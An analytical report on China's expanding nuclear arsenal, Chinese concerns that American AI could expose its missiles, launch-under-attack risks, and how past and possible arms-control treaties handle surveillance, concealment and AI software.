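China has roughly tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and is probably preparing some missiles for launch on warning of an attack. Chinese researchers fear that American AI will expose their country's missiles, but the build-up has several other plausible causes and began before much of the recent progress in AI. Russia, India and North Korea have also tried to make their missiles harder to find or destroy, though they seldom mention AI as a reason. Some of these measures make a crisis safer and others more dangerous.

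### What China is building

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for liquid-fuelled missiles, several bases for mobile launchers, more Type 094 submarines and a new class, the Type 096. The Pentagon expects the stockpile, now about 620 warheads, to exceed 1,000 by 2030, although it reported slower growth in 2024 than in earlier years.

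Silos are hard to hide, but China's new fields are farther inland than nearly all of its other intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. An attacker may also be unable to tell which silos are loaded. The Pentagon says China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of the 320 silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

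An attacker that did not know which of China's 320 silos held missiles would have to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed, to destroy perhaps 100 missiles. American intelligence may know more than commercial satellites show, and there is no evidence that China left silos empty to make an attacker use more warheads. Corruption may have caused some of the delay in loading the silos. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silo lids did not work properly. In spring 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs.

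### What Chinese researchers fear

In November 2026, Chris Buckley of The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley found military researchers warning that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive.

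In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), two civilian academics, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, argue that AI helps the United States find launch bases and submarines, makes its weapons more effective and strengthens its missile defences. In their view, these changes make a first strike more tempting by reducing the retaliation the United States would face. They say China is responding with missiles that are more mobile, better hidden and better able to penetrate defences, and is developing ways to weaken American surveillance, including electronic warfare.

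Much of Chinese analysts' evidence about American capabilities comes from American publications. They cite the 2018 Reuters article on the Pentagon's secret missile-hunting research, and Long and Green's account of hunting mobile missiles. They also cite a University of Missouri program that found suspected Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images, a much easier task than tracking a hidden nuclear launcher. American claims about a technology can therefore increase Chinese fears before anyone has shown that it works.

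Two other surveys of Chinese opinion draw on this article, China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* and Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), so the three publications are less independent than they seem. Yuan describes the fear that AI-aided surveillance could expose launchers on land and at sea. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) also expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, but because the technology spreads easily and is hard to trace.

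Chinese specialists disagree about how serious the threat is. A 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that swarms of drones could get through air defences and attack nuclear forces before those forces could retaliate. But a 2020 article cited in China Brief argued that drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened silos and would struggle to hunt launchers in remote mountains. It also questioned whether anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to track submarines across the ocean. Another Chinese expert thought AI might matter more for China's submarines, because China has fewer than the leading nuclear powers and they perform worse.

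Some Chinese researchers think AI could make nuclear war less likely. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued that better reconnaissance gives distrustful governments more credible information about each other. The report suggested that a state worried about a first strike could make its silos harder to destroy. China began building its new silo fields two years later, but a university report is weak evidence of the government's reasons.

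It is hard to know whether China's leaders share any of these views. Tong Zhao, who wrote a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report on China's build-up, doubts that nuclear experts have much influence under Xi Jinping's centralised rule. But the government restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so the views it allows into print are probably at least acceptable to it.

### The 90-second claim

Buckley's review cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, who wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Stanciuc reports no calculation, test or source behind the figure, so it is best read as evidence of what the researchers fear.

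Ding and Jiang do give a source for a similar claim, that a Carnegie Mellon University team used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They cite a 2020 article in the American magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. There is no evidence that the 90-second figure came from the Carnegie Mellon work.

AI could plausibly shorten the time needed to collect data, check it and prepare options. It can't make a president decide faster, and American policy in 2022 was to keep a human involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 90-second figure is therefore more plausible for the staff work before a decision than for the decision itself.

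The weapon's flight time affects how much a faster decision by the attacker would endanger a mobile launcher. The table is based on the assumptions that a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and that the attacker loses sight of it when the decision process begins.

| Weapon's flight time | Decision time | Distance the launcher can travel | Area where it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 sq km |
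| 30 minutes | 90 seconds | 16 km | 780 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 km | 710 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 6 km | 100 sq km |

The faster decision shrinks the area by a factor of 2.5 for a missile fired from the United States and by a factor of nearly seven for one fired from a nearby submarine. Even 100 square kilometres is a large area to destroy with one warhead, so the attacker would still need to track the launcher or use several weapons.

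### Early-warning counterstrike

*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) concludes that China is probably adopting early-warning counterstrike, the Chinese term for launching under attack. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science said China could launch after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but called for a high state of alert and rapid launch. China's November 2025 arms-control white paper also lists early warning and rapid response among the abilities its nuclear forces need.

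China has much of the equipment needed for an early-warning counterstrike. It has large warning radars at five or more sites, and American defence intelligence reported in 2024 that China was connecting its newer silos to an early-warning counterstrike system. Cheng counts three warning satellites, while the Pentagon thinks there were probably five by early 2025.

Chinese troops also seem to practise launching under attack. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. Kristensen and colleagues note that the battalion may have had conventional missiles. They also think China may only want to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without formally changing its policy.

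China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but its officials and military writers disagree about whether launching on warning would break that promise. A 2013 Chinese military textbook said it would not, but Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said it would and urged all nuclear states to give up the practice.

A false alarm is the main danger. The American system requires two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Either one alone would give a false alarm about every 2.7 years, but if their errors are independent, both would give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Requiring both sensors slightly increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each detects 99 per cent of attacks, both detect only about 98 per cent.

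Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation think China probably lacks a strict two-sensor rule. Chinese researchers are developing software that combines all the sensor data into one assessment, sometimes using AI. This is faster and can filter out random errors, but one badly faulty sensor might push the combined assessment past the alarm threshold, and an officer might not be able to see that only one sensor had caused the alarm. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI also found more concern about missing a real attack than about false alarms. That priority makes sense for a state that fears a disarming strike, but it increases the risk of launching by mistake.

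Domestic politics may limit how far China goes. Xi has removed many senior officers of the missile force in corruption investigations. Kristensen and colleagues think he is therefore unlikely to give the military warheads under normal circumstances, and a silo missile without a warhead can't take part in a nuclear launch within minutes. For similar reasons, Cheng doubts that Xi would let commanders launch without his approval.

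### Why is China building more weapons?

The table sets out the main explanations, most of which Cheng reviews.

| Explanation | What fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear or conventional attack on its missiles | Inland silos, mobile launchers, early warning | Why the build-up accelerated so sharply around 2020 |
| American missile defence | More warheads, and missiles designed to penetrate defences | Warning systems and survival drills |
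| A war over Taiwan | Regional missiles, and interest in smaller warheads | Why China needed so many intercontinental silos |
| Great-power status | Xi's aim of a "world-class military" | Why China chose these particular weapons |
| Domestic politics | Weaker debate under Xi, which may have removed restraints | What the extra weapons are for |

Fear of attack and missile defence are hard to separate because they affect the size of the arsenal in the same way:

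Warheads needed = *D* / (*s* × *m*)

The number of warheads China needs depends on how many it wants to land, the share that would survive a first strike, and the share of survivors that would get through missile defences. If China wants 30 warheads to land and expects 20 per cent to survive and half of those to get through, it needs 300. If better American reconnaissance cuts survival to 10 per cent, it needs 600. It also needs 600 if survival stays at 20 per cent but better defences let only a quarter through. An outsider who knows only the size of the arsenal can't tell whether China built it out of concern about reconnaissance or missile defences.

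The types of weapon are more informative. Missile defence alone would give China little reason to build early-warning radars or practise surviving attacks. Those measures fit the view of David Logan and Phillip Saunders, specialists on China's armed forces, that China wants a secure second-strike capability. They also think it wants more options in a war over Taiwan, and might eventually seek as many weapons as the United States if it decided that great-power status required them.

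Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition behind the build-up. In his account, Chinese leaders think the main problem is political, because they doubt that the United States accepts their system as legitimate and will coexist with it peacefully. If he is right, a promise not to target Chinese missiles would address only part of their fear.

AI probably did not cause China's original decision to expand its nuclear arsenal. Chinese writers feared precise conventional weapons and better surveillance before the silos appeared, and construction began in early 2020, before the largest recent advances in AI. But AI gives China another reason to continue, because its leaders have to plan for what American sensors may be able to find in the 2030s.

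### Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia openly trains its missile crews to avoid surveillance. When it exercised its Yars mobile missiles in March 2023, the defence ministry said the crews would practise camouflage and ways to counter modern aerial reconnaissance. Russia's nuclear doctrine also allows a nuclear response to an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Since a revision in November 2024, it has also allowed one on reliable warning of a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The revision says little about the sensors that would locate Russian forces for such an attack.

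India has started to put missiles on trains. After it launched an Agni-Prime missile from a railway launcher in September 2025, the defence ministry said the system could cross the country, fire at short notice and operate with "reduced visibility". The phrase clearly refers to avoiding detection, though not to AI. Saalman finds that Indian officials discuss AI mainly for border security and conventional war, and are reluctant to talk about nuclear uses.

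Pakistan has explained some of its new weapons as a response to missile defence. When it first tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, in January 2017, its military said the aim was to ensure that Pakistan's missiles could survive in a region with growing missile defences. More warheads on each missile help to overwhelm a defence, but they also make each launcher a more valuable target. The Ababeel is therefore weak evidence of a response to surveillance.

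North Korea has fired missiles from unusual hiding places, including a train in September 2021 and under a reservoir a year later. State media stressed that the railway system could fire from different parts of the country. Hiding launchers this way makes sense against South Korea's surveillance and conventional missiles, although North Korea did not say that AI was the reason.

North Korea has also prepared for an attack on its leaders. A September 2022 law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would start the strike. Either way, the law gives South Korea and the United States reason to think that killing Kim Jong Un might not prevent retaliation. It also increases the risk that confusion or a broken communications link starts a nuclear war.

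### Safer and more dangerous responses

| Response | How it protects the force | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines | The attacker can't find them | The opponent may build more attack submarines |
| Camouflage, decoys and dispersal | The attacker finds fewer launchers | A sudden dispersal can look like preparation for war |
| More silos | The attacker has to use more warheads | The opponent may enlarge its own arsenal |
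| Launch under attack | The missiles leave before the strike lands | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Attacks on satellites | The attacker loses sight of launchers | The opponent may think a nuclear strike is coming |
| Automatic or delegated launch | Retaliation doesn't depend on a few leaders | An accidental or unauthorised launch becomes more likely |

Quieter submarines are the safest of these responses because they protect missiles without requiring a quick decision. China's Type 096 could do this if it is much quieter than the Type 094. Camouflage and dispersal are also fairly safe if crews practise them routinely.

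The effect of China's new silos on stability is harder to judge. They improve crisis stability because an attacker would need more warheads for a disarming strike, but they worsen arms-race stability if the United States responds by adding warheads. The silos would become more attractive targets if China put several warheads on each missile. They could also worsen crisis stability if China comes to rely on launching the missiles before they are hit.

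A state that expects better concealment to protect many of its mobile launchers from detection has much less reason to keep its missiles ready to fire within minutes.

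## How did past arms control treat surveillance and concealment?

Past treaties protected the satellites that each side used to count the other's missiles, but they also let each side hide its mobile missiles in a crisis. The United States and Russia lost this arrangement in stages between 2020 and February 2026. Satellites and machine learning could take over much of the counting of silos and launchers, but they can't determine how many warheads a missile carries. Verifying compliance with a treaty takes far less surveillance than a disarming strike does, although machine learning has made some of the information a treaty reveals more useful to an attacker.

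### Countable but hard to target

Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft (2024) observe in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* that arms control rests on states' ability to count and verify weapons. But a state that relies on mobile launchers for its second-strike capability can't let an opponent know where they all are. If it limited itself to 200 launchers and published their positions every hour, an opponent could easily check the limit but could also use the positions to destroy the launchers.

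Verification and concealment can coexist because a verifier needs to know how many launchers exist, while an attacker needs to know where each one is when the weapon arrives. Submarines are the simplest case because satellites can count them in shipyards and ports but cannot track them once they dive. Mobile missiles are harder to count because a state can build them indoors and park them under trees.

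### SALT I: protecting the satellites

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile silos and limited missile submarines. A State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. The two governments settled on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

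Article V, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The concealment ban did not require changes to existing construction, assembly or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

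These bans also protected satellites that collected targeting data. A photograph that confirmed the number of silos also showed war planners where they were. This did little harm in 1972, because silos relied on hardening rather than secrecy for protection. The agreement did not limit mobile land-based missiles, for which the harm would have been much greater.

### START I: rules for mobile missiles

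START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile land-based missiles. According to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, mobile launchers needed special rules because their movement makes them hard to count.

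Inspectors did much of their counting at the factory. They could permanently monitor the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles, such as Votkinsk in Russia, and each missile had its own serial number. Because inspectors could count the missiles leaving the plant, they did not have to search for them in forests.

The main rules for road-mobile launchers come from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* and the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*.

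| What the launcher was doing | Limit | What the other side learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at its base | At most 10 launchers in a "restricted area" of up to 5 sq km | Number and location |
| Routine training or maintenance | Had to stay in a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 sq km | No notice |
| Exercise dispersal | Up to 30 days, twice in two years, inside the deployment area | Which bases were involved, up to 18 hours after the start |
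| Moving to another base | Up to 25 days, with at most 15 per cent of launchers (or five, if more) moving at once | Destination, 24 hours ahead; points on any route outside the deployment area, after arrival |
| Dispersal in a crisis | None | The start time and reasons, up to 18 hours after the start |

Launchers were therefore easy to count in the places where they were easiest to destroy. One or two nuclear warheads could destroy a restricted area, but a deployment area could be slightly larger than North Korea. If a deployment area that size were circular, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could get from the centre to the edge in less than seven hours, so a notice that arrived after 18 hours would hardly help an attacker find it.

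START I kept SALT's ban on concealment but exempted missile bases and deployment areas. A crew there could hide its launcher under a net in the forest but could not jam the satellites used to find it, because the treaty's ban on interference had no such exemption.

To check the numbers, either side could ask the other to display some of its road-mobile missile launchers. The other side then had up to 12 hours to open the garage roofs at the chosen sites and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The launchers had to stay in view until 18 hours after the request. One request could cover no more than a tenth of the road-mobile force, all at a single base. Each side could make seven requests a year, including those for bombers and rail-mobile missiles.

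Such small samples can still expose cheating. Suppose a state has 200 launchers at 20 sites and keeps extra ones at four of them. If its rival picks two sites at random each time, one display has a 37 per cent chance of including a site with extra launchers, and the chance rises to 96 per cent over seven displays. This assumes that the state can't drive the extra launchers away during the 12 hours' notice. An attacker who saw the same displays would never see more than a tenth of the launchers at once.

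The negotiators gave priority to the survival of nuclear forces in a crisis. During what the treaty called an operational dispersal, a state could send out any number of launchers, submarines and bombers for any length of time. It could also suspend inspections, displays and most notices. According to the official commentary, the two sides allowed these provisions to be suspended because they could endanger the forces' survival or reveal militarily significant information. Factory monitoring continued because it didn't reveal where launchers were. Notices of missile tests also continued because the other side might otherwise have mistaken a test for an attack.

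The 18-hour delay meant that a rival's satellites might detect launchers leaving their garages long before the official explanation arrived. A dispersal looks most like preparation for war in those first hours.

START I also banned tunnels that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had begun building three. The treaty allowed submarines to hide in the ocean, where they were hard to attack, but not in tunnels, where a country might evade inspections of their missiles.

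### New START: counting actual warheads

New START entered into force between the United States and Russia in 2011. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, it limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes the treaty's verification rules as less costly and complex than START I's. The treaty dropped the limits on the size of deployment areas but kept the database, the notices and both bans from SALT.

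The biggest change from START I to New START was in how the two sides counted warheads. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* shows how much the older rule came to overstate the American total. In July 2009, American forces had more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START I's rules, but the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

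This made the limit more accurate but also more dependent on inspectors, who now had to examine individual missiles. Under the old rule, an analyst could count silos in satellite images and multiply by a fixed number of warheads per missile. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons and included warhead counts, while Type Two covered weapons in storage and sites where a side had dismantled or converted weapons.

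### What the two sides lost

By early 2021 the two countries had made 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notices, about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The system then broke down in three stages.

| Date | What stopped | What the other side could no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Inspections, because of the pandemic | Checks on the warheads carried by individual missiles |
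| February–March 2023 | Russia's participation, including its notices | Declared numbers and movements |
| February 2026 | The treaty itself | Limits, and the bans on interference and concealment |

The first stage was a partial test of whether a treaty can work without inspectors. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists thought that notices and satellites provided adequate verification. But both sides were still exchanging data then, and could compare it with the results of nine years of inspections.

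The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* lists 526 deployed Russian missiles and bombers for March 2022, far below the limit of 700, and 1,474 warheads, close to the limit of 1,550. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that after Russia suspended its participation, the United States withheld its own data and notices and barred Russian inspectors. By January 2025, the State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was complying with the warhead limit, although it did not think Russia had exceeded it by much.

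Satellites alone could not verify how many warheads each missile carried. If Russia went from five warheads to ten on each of its 40 SS-18 missiles, it would add 200 warheads, but satellite images would show the same 40 silos. The images might show unusual activity while crews loaded the extra warheads, but routine maintenance can look similar.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that the treaty's expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their strategic nuclear forces for the first time in decades. The treaty also no longer bars either state from jamming the other's satellites or concealing new mobile launchers as they leave the factory. A state might do either to protect its missiles from attack, but its rival would then have to guess how many missiles it had, and would probably guess high.

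### What outsiders found in China

China has never accepted limits like these, so the discovery of its new silos shows how much satellites can reveal without a treaty. In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, revealed about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, which they had found in commercial satellite images from Planet. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami the next month, and analysts at the US Air Force's Air University identified a third in August.

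The builders put inflatable domes over the silos, which stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. The domes hid the work inside but made the grid easier to recognise.

These discoveries show that a few civilians can now detect a major nuclear build-up, which once required a government's spy satellites. But the discoveries came about 15 months after construction began at Yumen. If China had been bound by START I, it would have had to report each silo and its coordinates and missile type within five days of the start of digging. American intelligence may have known about the silos much earlier than the public.

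The pictures also did not show how many of the silos hold missiles, and the Pentagon and outside analysts still disagree about the number. An inspector could find out by looking inside.

### Can machines do the counting?

Machine learning could shorten the search for undeclared sites. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri tested a neural network on nearly 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The network picked out likely anti-aircraft missile sites for people to check, which cut the average search time from 60 hours to 42 minutes. Accuracy was about the same as that of experts working alone, at 90 per cent. At those rates, searching all of China would take about 75 hours instead of 6,400.

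The test supports using the program for verification more than for targeting. Anti-aircraft sites stay in one place and have a distinctive layout, much like silo fields. A verifier can also tolerate more mistakes than an attacker. If the program marks a fish farm as a missile site, an analyst can look again next week, but an attacker might waste a warhead on it.

Errors would still matter when a state was close to a treaty limit. If a program miscounted by 1 per cent, a state at a limit of 700 launchers might appear to have 707. The two sides would need to agree in advance how large a discrepancy justified an accusation, and how the accused state could clear itself. A government may also be reluctant to accept a count from its rival's secret software.

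Korda and Igor Morić developed a plan for this kind of remote checking in *Inspections Without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). They call it "cooperative technical means". States would monitor each other with satellites and automated image analysis, and each would make its weapons visible at agreed times, for example by opening a silo when a satellite passed overhead.

START I's displays are a direct precedent, and newer satellites would make them more useful because more frequent passes allow displays at shorter notice. The plan also avoids the political difficulty of letting foreign inspectors into a nuclear base. But opening a silo shows only the top of the missile, where a cover still hides the warheads. Remote checks therefore suit limits on launchers better than limits on warheads. Negotiators could return to START I's practice of counting a fixed number of warheads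 for each type of missile, and accept that some totals would be too high.

### Would verification help an attacker?

A government might refuse these measures because the pictures and data they provide could help an opponent find targets. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes disclosures designed to limit this risk. Under one proposal, Russia and the United States would tell each other how many sea-launched missiles they had deployed, but not what any particular ship carried.

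For mobile launchers, counting also needs far fewer observations than tracking. Checking a base once a month takes 12 satellite observations a year, while following a launcher with no gap longer than two minutes would take more than 260,000. The launcher can also leave after it is counted, and two hours after a display ended, it could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres.

This reply is strong but incomplete, because an attacker can now use old pictures to train machine learning programs to find launchers. A shortage of images of real launchers has made this training harder. Regular displays would supply such images, with the type of launcher already known. Crews could make the images less useful by changing a launcher's appearance in the field, but an opponent would still learn its exact size and shape. A treaty that required only a few brief displays would reveal less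 than one that required constant viewing.

A verifier who counts silos also knows where they will be later, because silos don't move. A country can still conceal which ones hold missiles. If China identified 100 of its 320 silos as loaded, an attacker could aim two warheads at each of those with only 200 warheads, instead of the 640 needed to target all 320 the same way.

China could avoid this by declaring how many missiles it has and opening a random sample of silos. If it declared 100 missiles and opened 32 silos, observers should see about ten missiles. If it really had 200, they should see about 20. China could then move the missiles they had seen. The United States planned something similar in 1979, when the Carter administration proposed to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, which would open at times so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles. President Reagan cancelled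 the scheme in 1981.

Moving missiles between silos is slow and expensive, and satellites might detect it. China would also have to decide that openness could make it safer. In 2021, Acton and colleagues thought China had not yet acknowledged that possibility.

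## Could a treaty limit the means of finding and striking nuclear forces?

A treaty could limit launchers, bombers and weapons in orbit, because other states can count them. It could not reliably limit the software that searches satellite images for launchers, because no known method would show whether a state had given it up. States could also count radar satellites, but the United States and China want them for conventional war and are unlikely to accept a low cap. The most practical way for a treaty to protect hidden weapons may be to count the launchers but let their owners hide them.

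### The standstill conundrum

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that networks of sensors and AI will eventually expose both mobile missiles and submarines. She expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose their secure second-strike capability at about the same time, in the early to mid-2040s, because they are all competing for the same technology. She calls this "transparency parity". An extra missile would then add little security, because an opponent could target it immediately. Every state would also have to keep its forces on high alert.

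The least convincing step in Gottemoeller's argument is her suggestion that equal vulnerability might be stabilising. Neither state gains by attacking first when both have vulnerable cities, but when their weapons are vulnerable, whichever attacks first gains enormously, and each has reason to fear that the other will. In Schelling's model, fear of a surprise attack is most dangerous under those conditions.

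Her timing also rests on optimistic assumptions about sensors. She thinks quantum sensing might expose submarines, but these sensors work only at short range. Launchers on land are easier to find, so Russia and China could lose their concealment long before the United States did. She accepts that "risky asymmetries" may appear along the way and that attacking a large mobile force in real time would be extraordinarily difficult.

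Gottemoeller expects states to respond with decoys, better concealment and defences around their missiles, but she also wants them to negotiate. They could promise not to target second-strike forces, exchange information about those forces, or limit the technologies and weapons that threaten them. The first two measures are rules of conduct and don't require counting anything. Limits are harder, and she warns that the simple hardware limits of older treaties will not be enough when so much depends on software.

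### Three tests for a workable limit

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied why some limits on weapons lasted and others collapsed, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Their findings suggest three main tests:

1. Do states want the limit? They weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering or instability it causes.
2. Is the line clear? "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule that permits some uses and forbids others.
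3. Can each state check that the others comply?

A limit is also easier to agree on if only a few states have to accept it. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules, but only two parties had to accept them, and the rules applied in peacetime. Formal inspections are not always necessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, had none, perhaps because states could watch each other build the ships.

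In *No Losers*, Perkovich expects future negotiators to concentrate on capabilities that threaten nuclear deterrents and that states can monitor well enough to restrain. Much of the technology for finding hidden weapons threatens deterrents but is hard to monitor. The table applies these tests to the main options.

| Proposed limit | What states would count | How they would check | Who would lose most | Likely evasion |
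|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks nuclear forces | Programs that find launchers or submarines | No reliable method | United States | Keep a copy, or retrain a civilian program |
| Radar satellites | Satellites, or their sharpest resolution | Track orbits and record radar pulses | United States, China, commercial operators | Buy images from companies or allies |
| Anti-submarine sensors | Attack submarines, sonar ships, seabed sensors | Satellites for vessels; nothing reliable for the seabed | United States | Lay sensors as research equipment |
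| Accurate conventional missiles | Launchers of missiles above a set range | Satellites, test monitoring, inspections | China and the United States | Move missiles to ships |
| Space-based missile defence | Tests and interceptors in orbit | Satellites, radar, intercepted signals | United States | Disguise interceptors as anti-satellite weapons |
| All launchers and bombers | Silos, vehicles, submarine tubes, aircraft | Declarations, satellites, inspections | China, which would give up secrecy | Hide extra mobile launchers |
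| All warheads | Deployed, stored and retired warheads | Inspections of storage sites | Russia | "Dismantle" warheads that do not exist |

### Why software is the hardest case

A ban on software that tracks nuclear forces fails the second and third tests. A launcher-finding program is a file, so satellites can't detect it, and a state could delete it in front of inspectors while keeping a copy elsewhere.

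The line between banned and permitted programs is also unclear, because the same program can have harmless uses. A network that recognises heavy vehicles can count lorries for an economist, help a relief agency find open roads, or help an inspector count launchers under a treaty. Newer image models can learn to recognise a rare object from only a few examples, so a state that destroyed its launcher-finding program could quickly make another from a permitted one.

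*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside but carried different numbers of warheads. No comparable measurement reveals what an AI system can do. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings, but experts do not yet agree on methods that would settle a dispute between governments.

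Scharre and Lamberth consider letting inspectors examine military software. Cryptography might one day allow them to confirm how a program behaves without seeing its secrets. But a state could install a different version after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. Constant monitoring could catch the change, though it might also raise an alarm if a state updated its software for an innocent reason just before a war. Putting the approved program on a chip that nobody can rewrite would prevent updates on that chip but not on others.

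### Could chips or records prove compliance?

Another proposal is to monitor the computers instead of the programs. A War on the Rocks article on AI competition between the United States and China describes hardware that could prove cryptographically how it had been used without disclosing the details. The article presents this mainly as a way to give each side early warning of the other's progress on the most advanced AI. Training such systems takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

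Searching for launchers takes much less computing. Suppose a program needs 2 trillion operations to examine a picture covering a quarter of a square kilometre, and an AI chip can perform 300 trillion operations a second. Covering Russia's 17 million square kilometres would take 68 million pictures. One chip could examine them all in about 126 hours, and 100 chips could do it in about an hour and a quarter. A large data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips, so the search would use a tiny fraction of its capacity.

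Records have a similar weakness, because they would cover only the computers a state had declared. The state could keep tamper-proof logs of every program run and every image examined on those computers, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered them. But it could also copy a program to an undeclared computer over a network or on a portable drive, and inspectors could not count those copies the way START I's inspectors could count mobile missiles at the factory gate.

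Militaries would also have to let a rival's monitoring equipment into their most secret intelligence systems, and a few hundred undeclared chips could still defeat the limit. Hardware checks are more promising for the very large AI projects that might give one state a decisive lead in weapons research.

In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about many technologies that support weapons but are not weapons. States cannot count them, inspections do not apply, and satellites reveal almost nothing about them. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that negotiators limit physical equipment instead. For example, if states were worried about swarms of small armed drones, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, because nobody could check a ban on only the intelligent ones. The equivalent for missile hunting would be limits on satellites, sensors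 and the weapons that use their data.

### Caps on radar satellites

Radar satellites are the easiest to count of the sensors that can find mobile launchers. Several governments and companies track objects in orbit, and an imaging radar has to transmit pulses that others can detect.

A cap on the number of reconnaissance satellites would protect mobile launchers well. If the satellites are evenly spaced, halving their number doubles the time a launcher goes unseen between passes and quadruples the area it could have reached. For a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour, cutting the number of passes from 30 to 15 a day increases that area from about 1,800 to 7,200 square kilometres. Enough satellites would remain to verify a treaty, because counting launchers at a base requires observing it only every few weeks.

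Negotiators could also limit how sharp the images are. Along the direction of the radar beam, the finest detail an imaging radar can distinguish is roughly:

Resolution = *c* / (2 × *B*)

Here *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the range of frequencies in each pulse. A resolution of 1 metre needs a range of about 150 megahertz, and 0.25 metres needs about 600 megahertz. Another state could record the pulses and calculate the resolution. But the owner could build a radar capable of finer resolution and use that capability only in a war. At a resolution of 3 metres, a 20-metre launcher would still appear as a row of six or seven dots, so the limit would make identification harder without preventing detection.

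The greater difficulty is that the cap would have to include commercial satellites. ICEYE, for example, is a Finnish company, and Finland has no nuclear weapons to protect. The United States and China would also have to give up satellites they want for finding ships and tanks. If they kept enough for that purpose, they would probably have enough to threaten mobile missiles.

Some specialists want more satellite observation. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* argues that the growing supply of satellite data could help leaders resist pressure for unnecessary arms build-ups, and supports a treaty against interfering with satellites. Gleason (2024), in a paper for the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, says governments should not use verification problems as an excuse to abandon limits in space. That is fair for radar satellites, because the main obstacle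 to limiting them is that states do not want to.

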